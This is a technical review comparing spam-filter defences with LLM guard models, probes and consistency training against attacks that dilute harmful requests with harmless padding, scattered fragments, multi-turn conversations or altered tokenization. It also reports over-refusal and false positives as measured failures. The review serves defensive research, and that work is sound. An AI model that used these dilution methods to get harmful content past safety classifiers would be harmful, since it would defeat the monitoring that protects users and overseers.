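If harmless text simply outweighed the harmful request, more padding should lead to fewer refusals. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this on four models working as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that uses simulated tools and pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones. In the main experiment, the researchers added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description.

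The effect of padding varied by model. As the padding grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell. Hadeliya and colleagues give its final rate as about 10% in their abstract, but write in the main text that it halved, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout, though they tested it only up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the input neared the model's context limit, then jumped.

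The same padding also made the models worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok refused less, but its score on harmful tasks also dropped sharply, so it did no more harm. This looks like a general loss of competence that includes the ability to refuse. Random tokens are an extreme test, though, and GPT-4.1-nano coped better with passages from novels or encyclopedia articles.

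More refusals don't necessarily mean better safety either, as Hadeliya and colleagues point out. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports tests on questions with a false premise, which a good answer would correct. As the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku went from always giving some answer to declining 89.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% of the time at 512,000 tokens. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may also have come from failing to process a confusing input rather than from detecting a harmful one.

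Agents can also refuse late. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, a small share of refusals came after the model had used a tool, and longer contexts raised that share, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An email filter decides before delivery, but an agent that refuses on the third step may already have done something harmful on the first two.

### Newer models hold up better on plain requests

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. As a control for a different experiment, they inserted 100 plainly worded harmful requests into the text of books. Without the added text, every model responded safely every time. On average, the models responded safely 96% of the time with 16,000 tokens of context and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude 4.5 models stayed at 100%,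 while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

These figures overstate how often the models refused. Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the request, so a response that missed the request also counted as safe. To check for this, they placed harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b handled 95% of them correctly without added text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens, so its 99% safety score at that length may include many requests that it never found. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a 2023 collection that developers have had years to train against. On requests from another collection, the same model's safety score fell from 98% to 92%.

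Even so, most of these models did far better than the guards in Chen and colleagues' tests. Those guards were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them almost entirely on short text. The most robust guard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, was built from GPT-oss-20b, which also did well in Fu and colleagues' control. This suggests that much of a guard's resistance to padding comes from how well its underlying model handles long text, though the evidence is only one pair of models. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Hadeliya and colleagues tested the Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which came out later in 2026.

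Missing a harmful request has different consequences for a guard and for the model it protects. If padding keeps the main model from finding the request, the attacker gets no refusal but no useful answer either. Padding the main model's input helps the attacker only if refusal weakens before the ability to do the task does, as it did in the reasoning models that Zhao and colleagues tested. If a guard misses the request, it lets the input through, and a more capable main model may still understand it. A small guard in front of a strong model is therefore the closest match to a spam filter in front of a human reader, where padding gets spam past the filter without stopping the reader from understanding it.

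## Does scoring text in segments stop dilution?

Guard models detected much more harm when Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful piece. This isn't possible in ordinary use, where the location of the harmful piece is unknown. A guard can instead use segment scoring, which means cutting the text into segments, scoring each one separately and flagging the whole text if any segment scores high enough. A short harmful passage then makes up a large share of at least one segment, however much harmless text surrounds it. Researchers tried segment scoring on email long before they tried it on language models.

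### An email as a bag of segments

Jorgensen and colleagues built their filter on multiple instance learning, a method developed in 1997 to predict whether a drug molecule binds to a protein. A molecule can take many shapes, and it binds if at least one of them fits. A chemist may know that a molecule binds without knowing which shape is responsible, so the method learns from bags of shapes, with a single label for each bag. The spam filter treats an email as a bag of segments and classifies it as spam if any segment is spam.

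The filter uses logistic regression to give each segment $j$ a spam probability $p_j$. For a message with $n$ segments, it then calculates

$$P(\text{spam}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-p_j)$$

If the segments are independent, the product of their probabilities of being innocent is the probability that every segment is innocent. Training adjusts the word weights until this formula predicts the labels of whole messages as well as possible, so nobody has to label the segments.

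Suppose a message has three segments with spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05. The formula gives 0.962 for the message. If a spammer adds good words to the last segment until its probability is zero, the result falls only to 0.960. In naive Bayes, enough good words could have outweighed the whole sales pitch. But the protection depends on the good words ending up in a different segment from the pitch, so it matters how the filter divides the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways:

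- Split-half cuts the message in the middle. Spammers usually put good words at the beginning or end to keep the pitch readable, so one half may be mostly pitch.
- Split-term sorts the words instead of cutting the text. Words typical of spam in the training mail go into one segment, words typical of ham into another, and neutral words into a third.
- Split-projection treats the message as a list of numbers, one per word, and compares it with a typical spam and a typical legitimate message. One segment represents how far the message points towards the typical spam, and the other how far it points towards the typical ham.
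- Split-subtraction makes one segment by subtracting the average spam from the message's numbers and another by subtracting the average ham.

For the first experiment, they sorted 36,674 emails by date into eleven batches, trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They picked the 1,000 words that were most frequent in legitimate mail relative to spam, and added up to 500 of them to half the spam in each test batch. The filters looked at only 500 words, so about nine in ten of the added words had no effect. The table shows recall, the share of spam caught, with each threshold set so that 90% of the blocked messages were spam.

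| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half the spam contained added words, so a recall of 0.5 means nearly all the padded messages got through. If the filters still caught unpadded spam at the old rate, logistic regression caught about 15% of the padded messages, split-half 37% and split-term 89%.

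Split-subtraction did no better than logistic regression, probably because each of its segments contains every word of the message, so good words lower both scores. Split-half resisted the attack fairly well until the spammer added more than about 50 good words. A longer block can move the midpoint of the message into the block, and then the half with the pitch contains good words too. Split-term avoids this problem because it puts good words in the innocent segment wherever they appear.

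Jorgensen and colleagues then traced the improvement to splitting the messages, because the same learning method without splitting behaved almost exactly like logistic regression. They also tested keeping only the segment of spam-like words. Adding good words no longer had any effect, but recall never rose above 0.757, even without an attack. Logistic regression restricted to spam-like words reached a recall of only 0.723.

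Innocent words are therefore useful evidence. A message that mentions a mortgage and a colleague's name is less likely to be spam than one that mentions only a mortgage, and a filter that ignores the name can't tell them apart. Split-term keeps some of this evidence, but it still missed 3.7% of spam with no added words, compared with 1.4% for logistic regression.

In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training mail and the 500 words each filter used, and added all the good words among them to every spam. Recall fell to 0.057 for logistic regression, 0.416 for split-half and 0.743 for split-term. Almost one in four of the messages split-term blocked was legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though they thought no real spammer would know so much. Split-term's recall was close to the 0.757 it could reach with spam-like words alone,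 perhaps because the attack had made the good words useless as evidence.

They also trained the filters on padded spam, which helped most of them, but split-term had the advantage of working without it.

### Guard models that read in segments

A guard model has no fixed list of innocent words to put in a separate segment, so it has to divide the text by position, as split-half does. But it can use many short segments instead of two halves, so that most of a long block of padding ends up in segments of its own.

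Chen and colleagues cut each input into consecutive segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, ran the guard on each segment, and labelled the input unsafe if the guard flagged any segment. The table shows the average F1 score of six guards, in percent. F1 combines precision and recall, so a guard can't get a high score by flagging everything.

| Length of input in words | Whole text | 256-word segments | 64-word segments |
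|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 78.1 | 76.1 |

Segment scoring removed most of the decline with length, without retraining. It did not help on the shortest inputs, which had little padding to separate.

The best segment length varied, so Chen and colleagues chose one for each guard according to the length of the input and whether it was a prompt or an answer. They also ran the guard on the whole text first and kept the result if it was "unsafe". This method raised the average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0 on inputs set aside for testing. It also helped on test sets they had not used to choose the segment lengths. In one of these, where harmful requests were hidden in harmless passages written by a language model, the share caught rose from 65% to 81%.

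The gains varied a lot between guards. Two versions of Nemotron Guard improved by about 40 points on average over the five test sets, while PolyGuard, which already resisted dilution fairly well, didn't improve. The most impressive result, a rise from 74% to 100% on prompts filled with harmful examples, is the least informative, because nearly every segment of such a prompt contains something harmful and the test set had no harmless prompts to show how many the guards would wrongly flag.

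On the main test set, which included harmless inputs, the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. These rates are high partly because the harmless pieces came from safety benchmarks, some of which include innocent text chosen because it looks suspicious. The method also made the guards process 1.4 times as many tokens for the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many for the longest.

Chen and colleagues compared segment scoring with a method that leaves the text whole. In the heads that focus most on harmful text, this method divides the raw attention scores by a number below 1, which widens the gap between harmful and harmless tokens. In the earlier example with 50 harmful tokens among 32,000 harmless ones, dividing by 0.5 would double the harmful tokens' advantage from 3 to 6 and raise their share of attention from 3% to 39%. In the guards they tested, the method raised F1 to 76.4, less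 than segment scoring did, but the false positive rate rose only to 21.9%. The method requires access to the guard's internals, while segment scoring only requires the ability to run the guard.

### Where the cuts fall

Scoring text in segments can still miss a harmful passage if the passage is split between segments or shares one with a lot of harmless text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on requests to translate hateful text. They placed each of 94 hateful passages among three news passages of 250 to 350 words, and had the guards read the input either whole or in segments of up to 300 words. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still produced a harmful translation with each guard in place.

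| Guard | Hateful text alone | With news, read whole | With news, read in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Adding about 900 words of news made all three versions of Llama Guard miss harmful text in most cases, and scoring the text in segments prevented most of these failures. The added news had little effect on OpenAI's moderation service even without segment scoring, so the choice of guard mattered at least as much as segment scoring.

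The remaining failures may come from where the text was cut. The news passages varied in length, so a cut could split the hateful passage and leave each part next to harmless news. If so, overlapping segments would help, because any passage shorter than the overlap would fit whole inside at least one segment, though they would take more computation. Chu and colleagues tested only one category of harm and didn't report how many harmless translations the segments would have blocked.

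A sliding window is a segment that moves along the text in steps. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from Astroware AI that reads one window immediately and slides a window over longer inputs in the background. This keeps the delay short for ordinary prompts. But if the main model doesn't wait for the background check, it may start answering a long prompt before the guard reaches the harmful part.

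Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested windows on kNNGuard, a guard that needs no training. The guard compares a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt with those for 50 harmless and 50 harmful examples, then classifies the prompt by the labels of the most similar examples. Ronchetti measured the probability that a harmful prompt would score higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this probability averaged only 0.554 over two models.

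Comparing long prompts with long examples instead of short ones raised this to 0.722. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828. Taking only the highest score gave 0.815, perhaps because one unusual score could then determine the result. Reading activations at these positions required no extra runs of the language model.

This is weaker evidence about dilution than it looks. Ronchetti found signs of harm at the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts, rather than hidden in one place. The activations at each point also reflect all the text before it, so the windows weren't separate segments, and harmless text at the start could still influence every later score.

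The same method didn't help with another task, checking whether an answer agreed with a passage. The score fell from 0.607 to 0.562, though with considerable uncertainty. The answer came at the end, so the activations at earlier points contained no information about it. A guard can't compare distant parts of a text if its window includes only one of them.

### More segments, more false positives

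Each additional segment gives a guard another chance to flag something harmless. If the guard wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless text with $n$ segments is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 segments has a $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, chance of at least one false flag. A prompt of a million tokens has about 3,900 segments of 256 tokens, and its chance would be 98%. To keep the overall rate at 0.1% with 100 segments, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless segment in 100,000. Its developer would have to raise the threshold, and the guard would then miss more harmful text.

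*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average false positive rate of 3.5% for the larger version of its guard on seven benchmarks. At that rate, a guard that scored ten independent windows per input would wrongly flag at least one window in 30% of harmless inputs. The rate on ordinary text is probably lower, because safety benchmarks contain many borderline prompts, but a guard that works well on short prompts can still be unusable on long ones without a new threshold.

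Real errors are not independent, and Chen and colleagues measured what happens instead. With 64-word segments, the average false positive rate of their six guards rose like this:

| Number of segments | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 4 | 21.8% |
| 16 | 30.8% |
| 64 | 44.3% |
| 256 | 64.2% |
| 512 | 75.5% |

Between 4 and 16 segments, each extra segment caused the guards to flag about 1% of the harmless inputs they would otherwise have passed. At that rate, they would have flagged more than 99% of harmless inputs with 512 segments. The measured rate rose more slowly, perhaps because similar segments tend to receive the same verdict. The figures also average over guards, so an overcautious guard may have flagged almost everything early on while the others had few false positives. The independence formula overstates the problem here, but a guard that flags three quarters of harmless long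 texts is still useless for most purposes.

Longer segments mean fewer chances for error. When the guards scored 32,768-word inputs in 512-word segments, they flagged 34.9% of the harmless ones, less than half the rate with 64-word segments. But a longer segment leaves more room for harmless text around a harmful passage, so the developer has to balance false positives against dilution.

### Probes that score every token

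A probe can score each token separately, so a segment can be as short as one token. Whether padding dilutes the result then depends on how the token scores are combined. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several ways of combining them for a probe meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The simplest rule takes the mean. If $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ and $w$ is a list of learned weights, the score for $n$ tokens is

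$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

The other rules first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which turns them into a shorter list $y_j$. An attention probe then takes a weighted average instead of a plain one. It has several heads, and each head $h$ has learned weights $v_h$, which score the tokens, and $q_h$, which decide how much each token counts:

$$\sum_{h}\frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h\cdot y_j}}$$

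This is the same softmax calculation that spreads attention thin in guard models, so enough harmless tokens can still outweigh a harmful one.

A maximum rule, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, uses only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$\sum_{h}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Harmless tokens can't pull this score down, but a single harmless token with an unusually high score can push it up. The rule that they selected for further tests is a compromise. It takes the attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. For a single head, with $a_j = e^{q\cdot y_j}$, the score is

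$$\max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

If ten neighbouring tokens in a harmful request score 5 each, the highest ten-token average is 5, and padding can't lower it. If a harmless text contains one stray token that scores 5 among tokens that score 0, the maximum token score is also 5, but with equal weights the highest ten-token average is only 0.5.

The researchers trained nearly all the probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, including harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of code.

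| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, applied to a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and almost all the long ones, which is what we'd expect if the code diluted the signal. The maximum rules instead flagged harmless prompts, since at least one harmless token in a prompt of close to a million is likely to get a high score. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on short prompts, which have far fewer tokens that could score high by chance, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have prevented some of these false positives.

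The selected probe largely solved both problems without training on long prompts. The attention probe did about as well once its training included them, but this made training 22 times as expensive. Either a different aggregation or relevant training data can therefore prevent dilution in a probe. Google has used these findings in the probes it runs on Gemini.

Developers can also use a second classifier to reduce false positives. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent inputs with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. In a similar system, a second classifier could check everything that segment scoring flags. If segment scoring flagged 9.5% of harmless texts and the second classifier wrongly confirmed 1% of these, the final false positive rate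 would be about 0.1%. The second classifier would need enough of the surrounding text to recognise an innocent explanation, but not so much that dilution returned.

None of this makes a probe secure against attacks designed to get past it. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In one of their tests, another model rewrote short harmful requests to disguise them. The selected probe missed 42% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Segment scoring can't help much when the prompt is short and the disguise is in the wording of the request.

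### Harm that no single segment shows

Segment scoring relies on a harmful text having at least one segment that looks harmful by itself. Jorgensen and colleagues showed how a spammer could get around this by scattering good words throughout a message instead of adding them in a block. Both halves then contained plenty of good words, and the recall of split-half fell from 0.673 to 0.506. This was below the 0.567 of plain logistic regression, which ignores word order and so was unaffected. Split-term was also unaffected because it sorts words regardless of their position, a protection that a guard model lacks if it cuts text by position.

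A request to a language model may be harmful as a whole even if each part is harmless. Shorter segments make this harm harder to detect, because they separate the parts that the guard would need to score together.

Conversations that turn harmful over several turns give some indication of how hard this is. In Kramár and colleagues' study, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks in a set of these conversations, the mean probe missed 63% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Another probe, which took the maximum of a moving average, missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, so its lower miss rate came mostly from flagging more conversations overall. This isn't a clean test of scattered harm, since the conversations eventually became explicit and the probes' training data included only 41 attacks of this kind.

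A guard could instead combine weak evidence from many segments, as the spam formula of Jorgensen and colleagues does. Ten segments with a harm probability of 0.2 each give a combined score of 0.89, whereas their maximum is 0.2. But a hundred segments with a probability of 0.02 each give 0.87, and a long harmless document could easily have such scores. This is the same calculation as for false positives. The formula gives ten related hints and a hundred unrelated ones similar scores because it doesn't account for how the segments fit together.

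One response is to judge the model's answer together with the request. An answer to a scattered request usually has to bring the parts together to be useful to the attacker, so the harm may be more concentrated in the answer than in the request. But the answer can look harmless to a guard that reads it without the request, for example if the request gave innocent names to dangerous things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate checks of input and output with a classifier that judges the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Their system screens all traffic with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

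Reading a long conversation as a whole can bring dilution back. A developer could score segments to find concentrated harm and also run a classifier on the full context to find connections between the parts. Even then, an attacker could ask for the parts in separate conversations or from separate accounts. To detect this, the developer would have to compare each user's conversations and also look across accounts.

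## Can a classifier be built so that harmless text cannot lower its score?

Segment scoring separates most of the padding from a harmful passage, but padding that ends up in the same segment can still lower the score. A developer could instead try to build a monotone classifier, whose harm score can never fall when text is added to the input, so adding harmless text would not help an attacker. Making a spam filter monotone is easy but reduces its accuracy.

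### A filter with no negative weights

A linear filter is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, let $w_i$ be the word's weight, and let $b$ be a constant. The filter blocks the message if

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b \geq 0$$

Suppose a spammer adds words to message $x$ and gets message $x'$. Every word of $x$ is still there, so the two scores differ only by the weights of the new words:

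$$\text{score}(x') - \text{score}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{added}} w_i \geq 0$$

If the filter blocked $x$, it also blocks $x'$. The constant $b$ has to be negative, because otherwise the filter would block even an empty message.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained filters like this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Words typical of legitimate mail, such as "meeting" and "attached", end up with a weight of zero. Training still uses legitimate mail to set how much evidence of spam the filter requires.

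They tested the idea on two public collections totaling about 113,000 emails. The filters recorded which of the 10,000 most common words each message contained. The simulated spammer knew every weight and added the words that counted most strongly toward a message being legitimate.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam | Good words needed to get all spam through |
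|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 7 |
| 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | Impossible |
| 2007 | Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | Impossible |

Added words cannot lower the non-negative filter's score, but the share of missed spam rose from 0.7% to 18% on the 2006 mail. If the test mail contained the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, the filter also blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007. That is far too much for a filter working alone, and raising the threshold to protect legitimate mail would let through even more spam.

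Fleshman and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because the ordinary filters caught nothing under attack. They also note that their 2006 filter did better than Jorgensen and colleagues' split-term filter did in its harshest test, though some of the difference may come from their larger vocabulary. Jorgensen and colleagues also lost a lot of accuracy when they discarded the innocent words.

### When adding something also removes something

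Fleshman and colleagues ran a similar test on malware, or harmful programs. An attacker can extend a program file with a section that never runs, just as a spammer can add words that nobody reads. MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, missed 95.4% of malicious files after this attack.

A neural network can be monotone too, if raising any layer's inputs never lowers its outputs. MalConv computes features at each position in the file and keeps the highest value of each, so appending bytes shouldn't lower these values. With non-negative weights in the layers, only 0.6% of files evaded detection. Accuracy without an attack fell from 94.1% to 89.4%.

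In theory, no files should have got through. MalConv reads a fixed length of 2.1 million bytes and fills any unused space with a special value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network learned to treat the filler as slight evidence of malware. An added section replaced some of the filler and removed that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well as chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest giving the filler no influence on the score.

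The proof for a linear filter therefore assumes that adding words leaves all the other evidence unchanged. This assumption fails for a filter that measures each word as a share of the message, even if none of its weights is negative, because padding makes "pills" a smaller share. It also fails for a filter that reads only the beginning of a message, because padding at the top can push the sales pitch past the part it reads, as may have happened in Tang and Li's tests.

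### Attacks that remain

A spammer can still lower a monotone filter's score by removing or disguising incriminating words, for example with the synonyms and altered spellings that Karlberger and colleagues used. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to do this extra work is valuable in itself. It is probably more valuable against malware than against spam, because a program has to keep working after the change, while a person can still read a misspelled advertisement.

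Microsoft has used monotone malware classifiers in its antivirus service since late 2018. It took the idea from *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018). Microsoft reports that these classifiers detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both kinds. One monotone classifier protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the others missed.

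This is good evidence that a monotone classifier is a useful addition, even if it is too inaccurate to use alone. But Microsoft uses a further classifier to combine the verdicts, and the whole system is monotone only if low scores from the ordinary classifiers can't override a high score from a monotone one. Fleshman and colleagues instead propose using the ordinary classifier until there are signs of an attack, then switching to the monotone one.

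### Spreading the weight

A less drastic approach keeps the negative weights but prevents a few words from deciding the verdict. Lowd and Meek's maxent filter already had a mild version of this. Its training chose the weights that maximised

$$\log P(\text{labels}\mid\text{messages}) - \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term penalises large weights, and a smaller $\sigma^2$ makes the penalty stronger. Because the penalty squares each weight, one weight of 2 is penalised as much as four weights of 1, although the four add up to twice as much. Lowd and Meek set $\sigma^2$ to 0.1 because this gave the best results on mail held back from training. When they later strengthened the penalty, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words.

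This penalty applies to all large weights, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a filter to withstand a specific kind of damage, the loss of the $K$ most useful words in each message. Let $y_i$ be +1 if message $i$ is spam and −1 if it is ham. The filter minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i + s_i\bigr)$$

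Here $s_i$ is the total contribution of the $K$ words that do most to produce the correct verdict on message $i$, and $C$ sets how much errors matter compared with large weights. Without $s_i$, this is an ordinary support vector machine, which tries to put every message on the correct side of the threshold with a margin of at least 1. Adding $s_i$ requires each message to keep that margin even after those $K$ words are removed.

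Suppose four words in a spam message contribute 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 2.8. If $K$ is 2, the worst deletion removes the first two words and leaves 0.5, and training penalises the shortfall. If each word contributes 0.7 instead, the total is the same, but deleting any two words leaves 1.4, so there is no penalty.

Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 emails and deleted words from the test messages. Their filter made fewer errors than a support vector machine on both email collections, and on one it did better even with nothing deleted. On the other, which had 185 word features, the advantage disappeared after more than 20 deletions, when neither filter was useful. The tests seem to have deleted words at random, so they don't show how the filter would perform against a spammer who chose which words to delete.

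Deleting words during training imitates spammers who disguise bad words, not spammers who add good ones. But the training also deletes the most innocent words from legitimate mail, so the filter can't rely on a few of them to accept a message. This could help against added good words, though Globerson and Roweis didn't test it.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, aimed to make the weights as even as possible. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, describe one of their methods, which trains $L$ linear filters on the same messages, gives each filter a different random selection of words, and averages the weights:

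$$w_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_i^{(l)}$$

A filter trained without the strongest words relies more on the weaker ones. Suppose "meeting" has a weight of −4 and "attached" a weight of −0.5 when a filter is trained on both, but "attached" gets −2 when "meeting" is left out. If each word has a one-half probability of being included in each filter, the average weights are −2 for "meeting" and about −0.6 for "attached". The ratio between them falls from eight to about three. Averaging the weights still produces a single linear filter, so the method takes more computation only during training.

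Biggio and colleagues recognised this as nearly the same as an established way of building ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that decide together. They tested whether that method and bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the messages, would even out the weights in spam filters. They describe the results as hints that ensembles may be useful.

Biggio and colleagues found no clear evidence for the more common argument for ensembles, that an attacker has to fool several classifiers instead of one. They cite a study of identity checks that combined several physical traits, where faking just one trait was enough to get through. Evening out the weights doesn't always help either. Fleshman and colleagues report that Grosse and colleagues tried in 2016 to limit a malware classifier to features of nearly equal importance and found this ineffective.

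Lowd and Meek's figures suggest how much spreading the weight could help. If every good word in their maxent filter had only the average weight, a spammer who knew the weights would need 44 words instead of two. That is 22 times as many, but still only a short paragraph. Spreading the weight would help a guard model less, because the Wikipedia padding in Chen and colleagues' tests worked without any specially chosen words.

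### Why guard models are hard to make monotone

Non-negative weights would not make an ordinary guard model monotone, because padding would still take attention away from the harmful text and could raise the score for "safe" above the score for "unsafe".

Fleshman and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers that choose between many labels. An attacker can get a picture of a cat labeled as a potato by adding enough evidence of a potato, without removing any evidence of the cat. Non-negative weights don't prevent this in a network with a softmax output, because the network has an equivalent without the constraint. Fleshman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each label, which helped against weaker attacks but failed against stronger ones.

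A developer can bring a guard closer to being monotone by having it score every run of 256 consecutive words and flag the text when any run scores high enough. Padding before or after a harmful passage leaves all the original runs in place, so it can't change the verdict from harmful to harmless, though words inserted into the middle of the passage still could. If a probe takes the maximum score over tokens in a model that reads only from left to right, text added after the request can't lower that score, but text added before it can.

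Chen and colleagues compared segment scoring with attention-head sharpening, which keeps the guard's normal way of reading but reduces the competition for attention. They divided the raw attention scores by a number between 0.1 and 0.7 in the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most favour harmful text. Choosing the heads requires examples where the location of the harmful text is known, but sharpening them afterwards doesn't.

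The best single setting raised the average F1 score of six guards from 59.8 to 74.2 on inputs of 4,096 words, and from 40.2 to 56.2 on inputs of 32,768 words. The latter is still well short of segment scoring. Too much sharpening can do harm. Dividing by 0.1 in 10% of the heads lowered the score on 256-word inputs from 82.7 to 79.0.

Sharpening raised false positives on the main test set but reduced them on two sets of long answers from language models. With settings chosen for each guard and length, false positives fell from 26.3% to 20.4% on one set and from 24.9% to 15.8% on the other, while F1 rose by 20 and 15 points. Chen and colleagues recommend sharpening when computation is limited, and segment scoring when catching as much harm as possible matters most.

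Sharpening doesn't make the guard monotone. In the earlier example, dividing by 0.5 adds 3 to the harmful tokens' advantage, so an attacker needs about $e^3$, or 20, times as much padding to reduce them to the same share of attention. A limit on input length could prevent an attacker from adding that much padding, but without a limit, enough padding would still work.

### Training for the same answer

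A developer can also leave the architecture alone and train the model to respond to a padded request as it would to the plain one. This is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to behave alike on a set of related inputs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the version that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer gives the original model a plain prompt $x_0$ and records its response $y$. Further training then makes that response more likely on the other prompts in the set, $X$, by minimising

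$$-\sum_{x \in X,\; x \neq x_0} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes $y$ in reply to $x$. If the original model refused the plain request, it learns to refuse the variants. If it answered, it learns to answer them too. Nobody has to label the requests as harmful or harmless, but the model also keeps any mistakes it made on the plain versions. The 2026 paper cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can make a model's existing bad behaviour worse.

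Another version matches the model's activations instead of its output. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two and found that matching the output defended better against jailbreaks, while matching the activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested consistency when the text stays the same but is divided into tokens differently. A model normally divides a text in one standard way, but many other divisions are possible, and some weaken refusal. Wolf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to alternative divisions of a prompt as the original model had responded to the standard one.

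They then ran a new search against each trained model for the most damaging divisions of 200 harmful requests kept out of training. This is a much more demanding test than reusing attacks found on the original model, which might fail only because the model has changed. The table shows the results for tests with one answer per request, and refusals of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound risky.

| Training | Successful attacks | Safe prompts refused |
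|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Consistency of output | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency of activations | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary training on refusals and answers | 2.0% | 23.5% |
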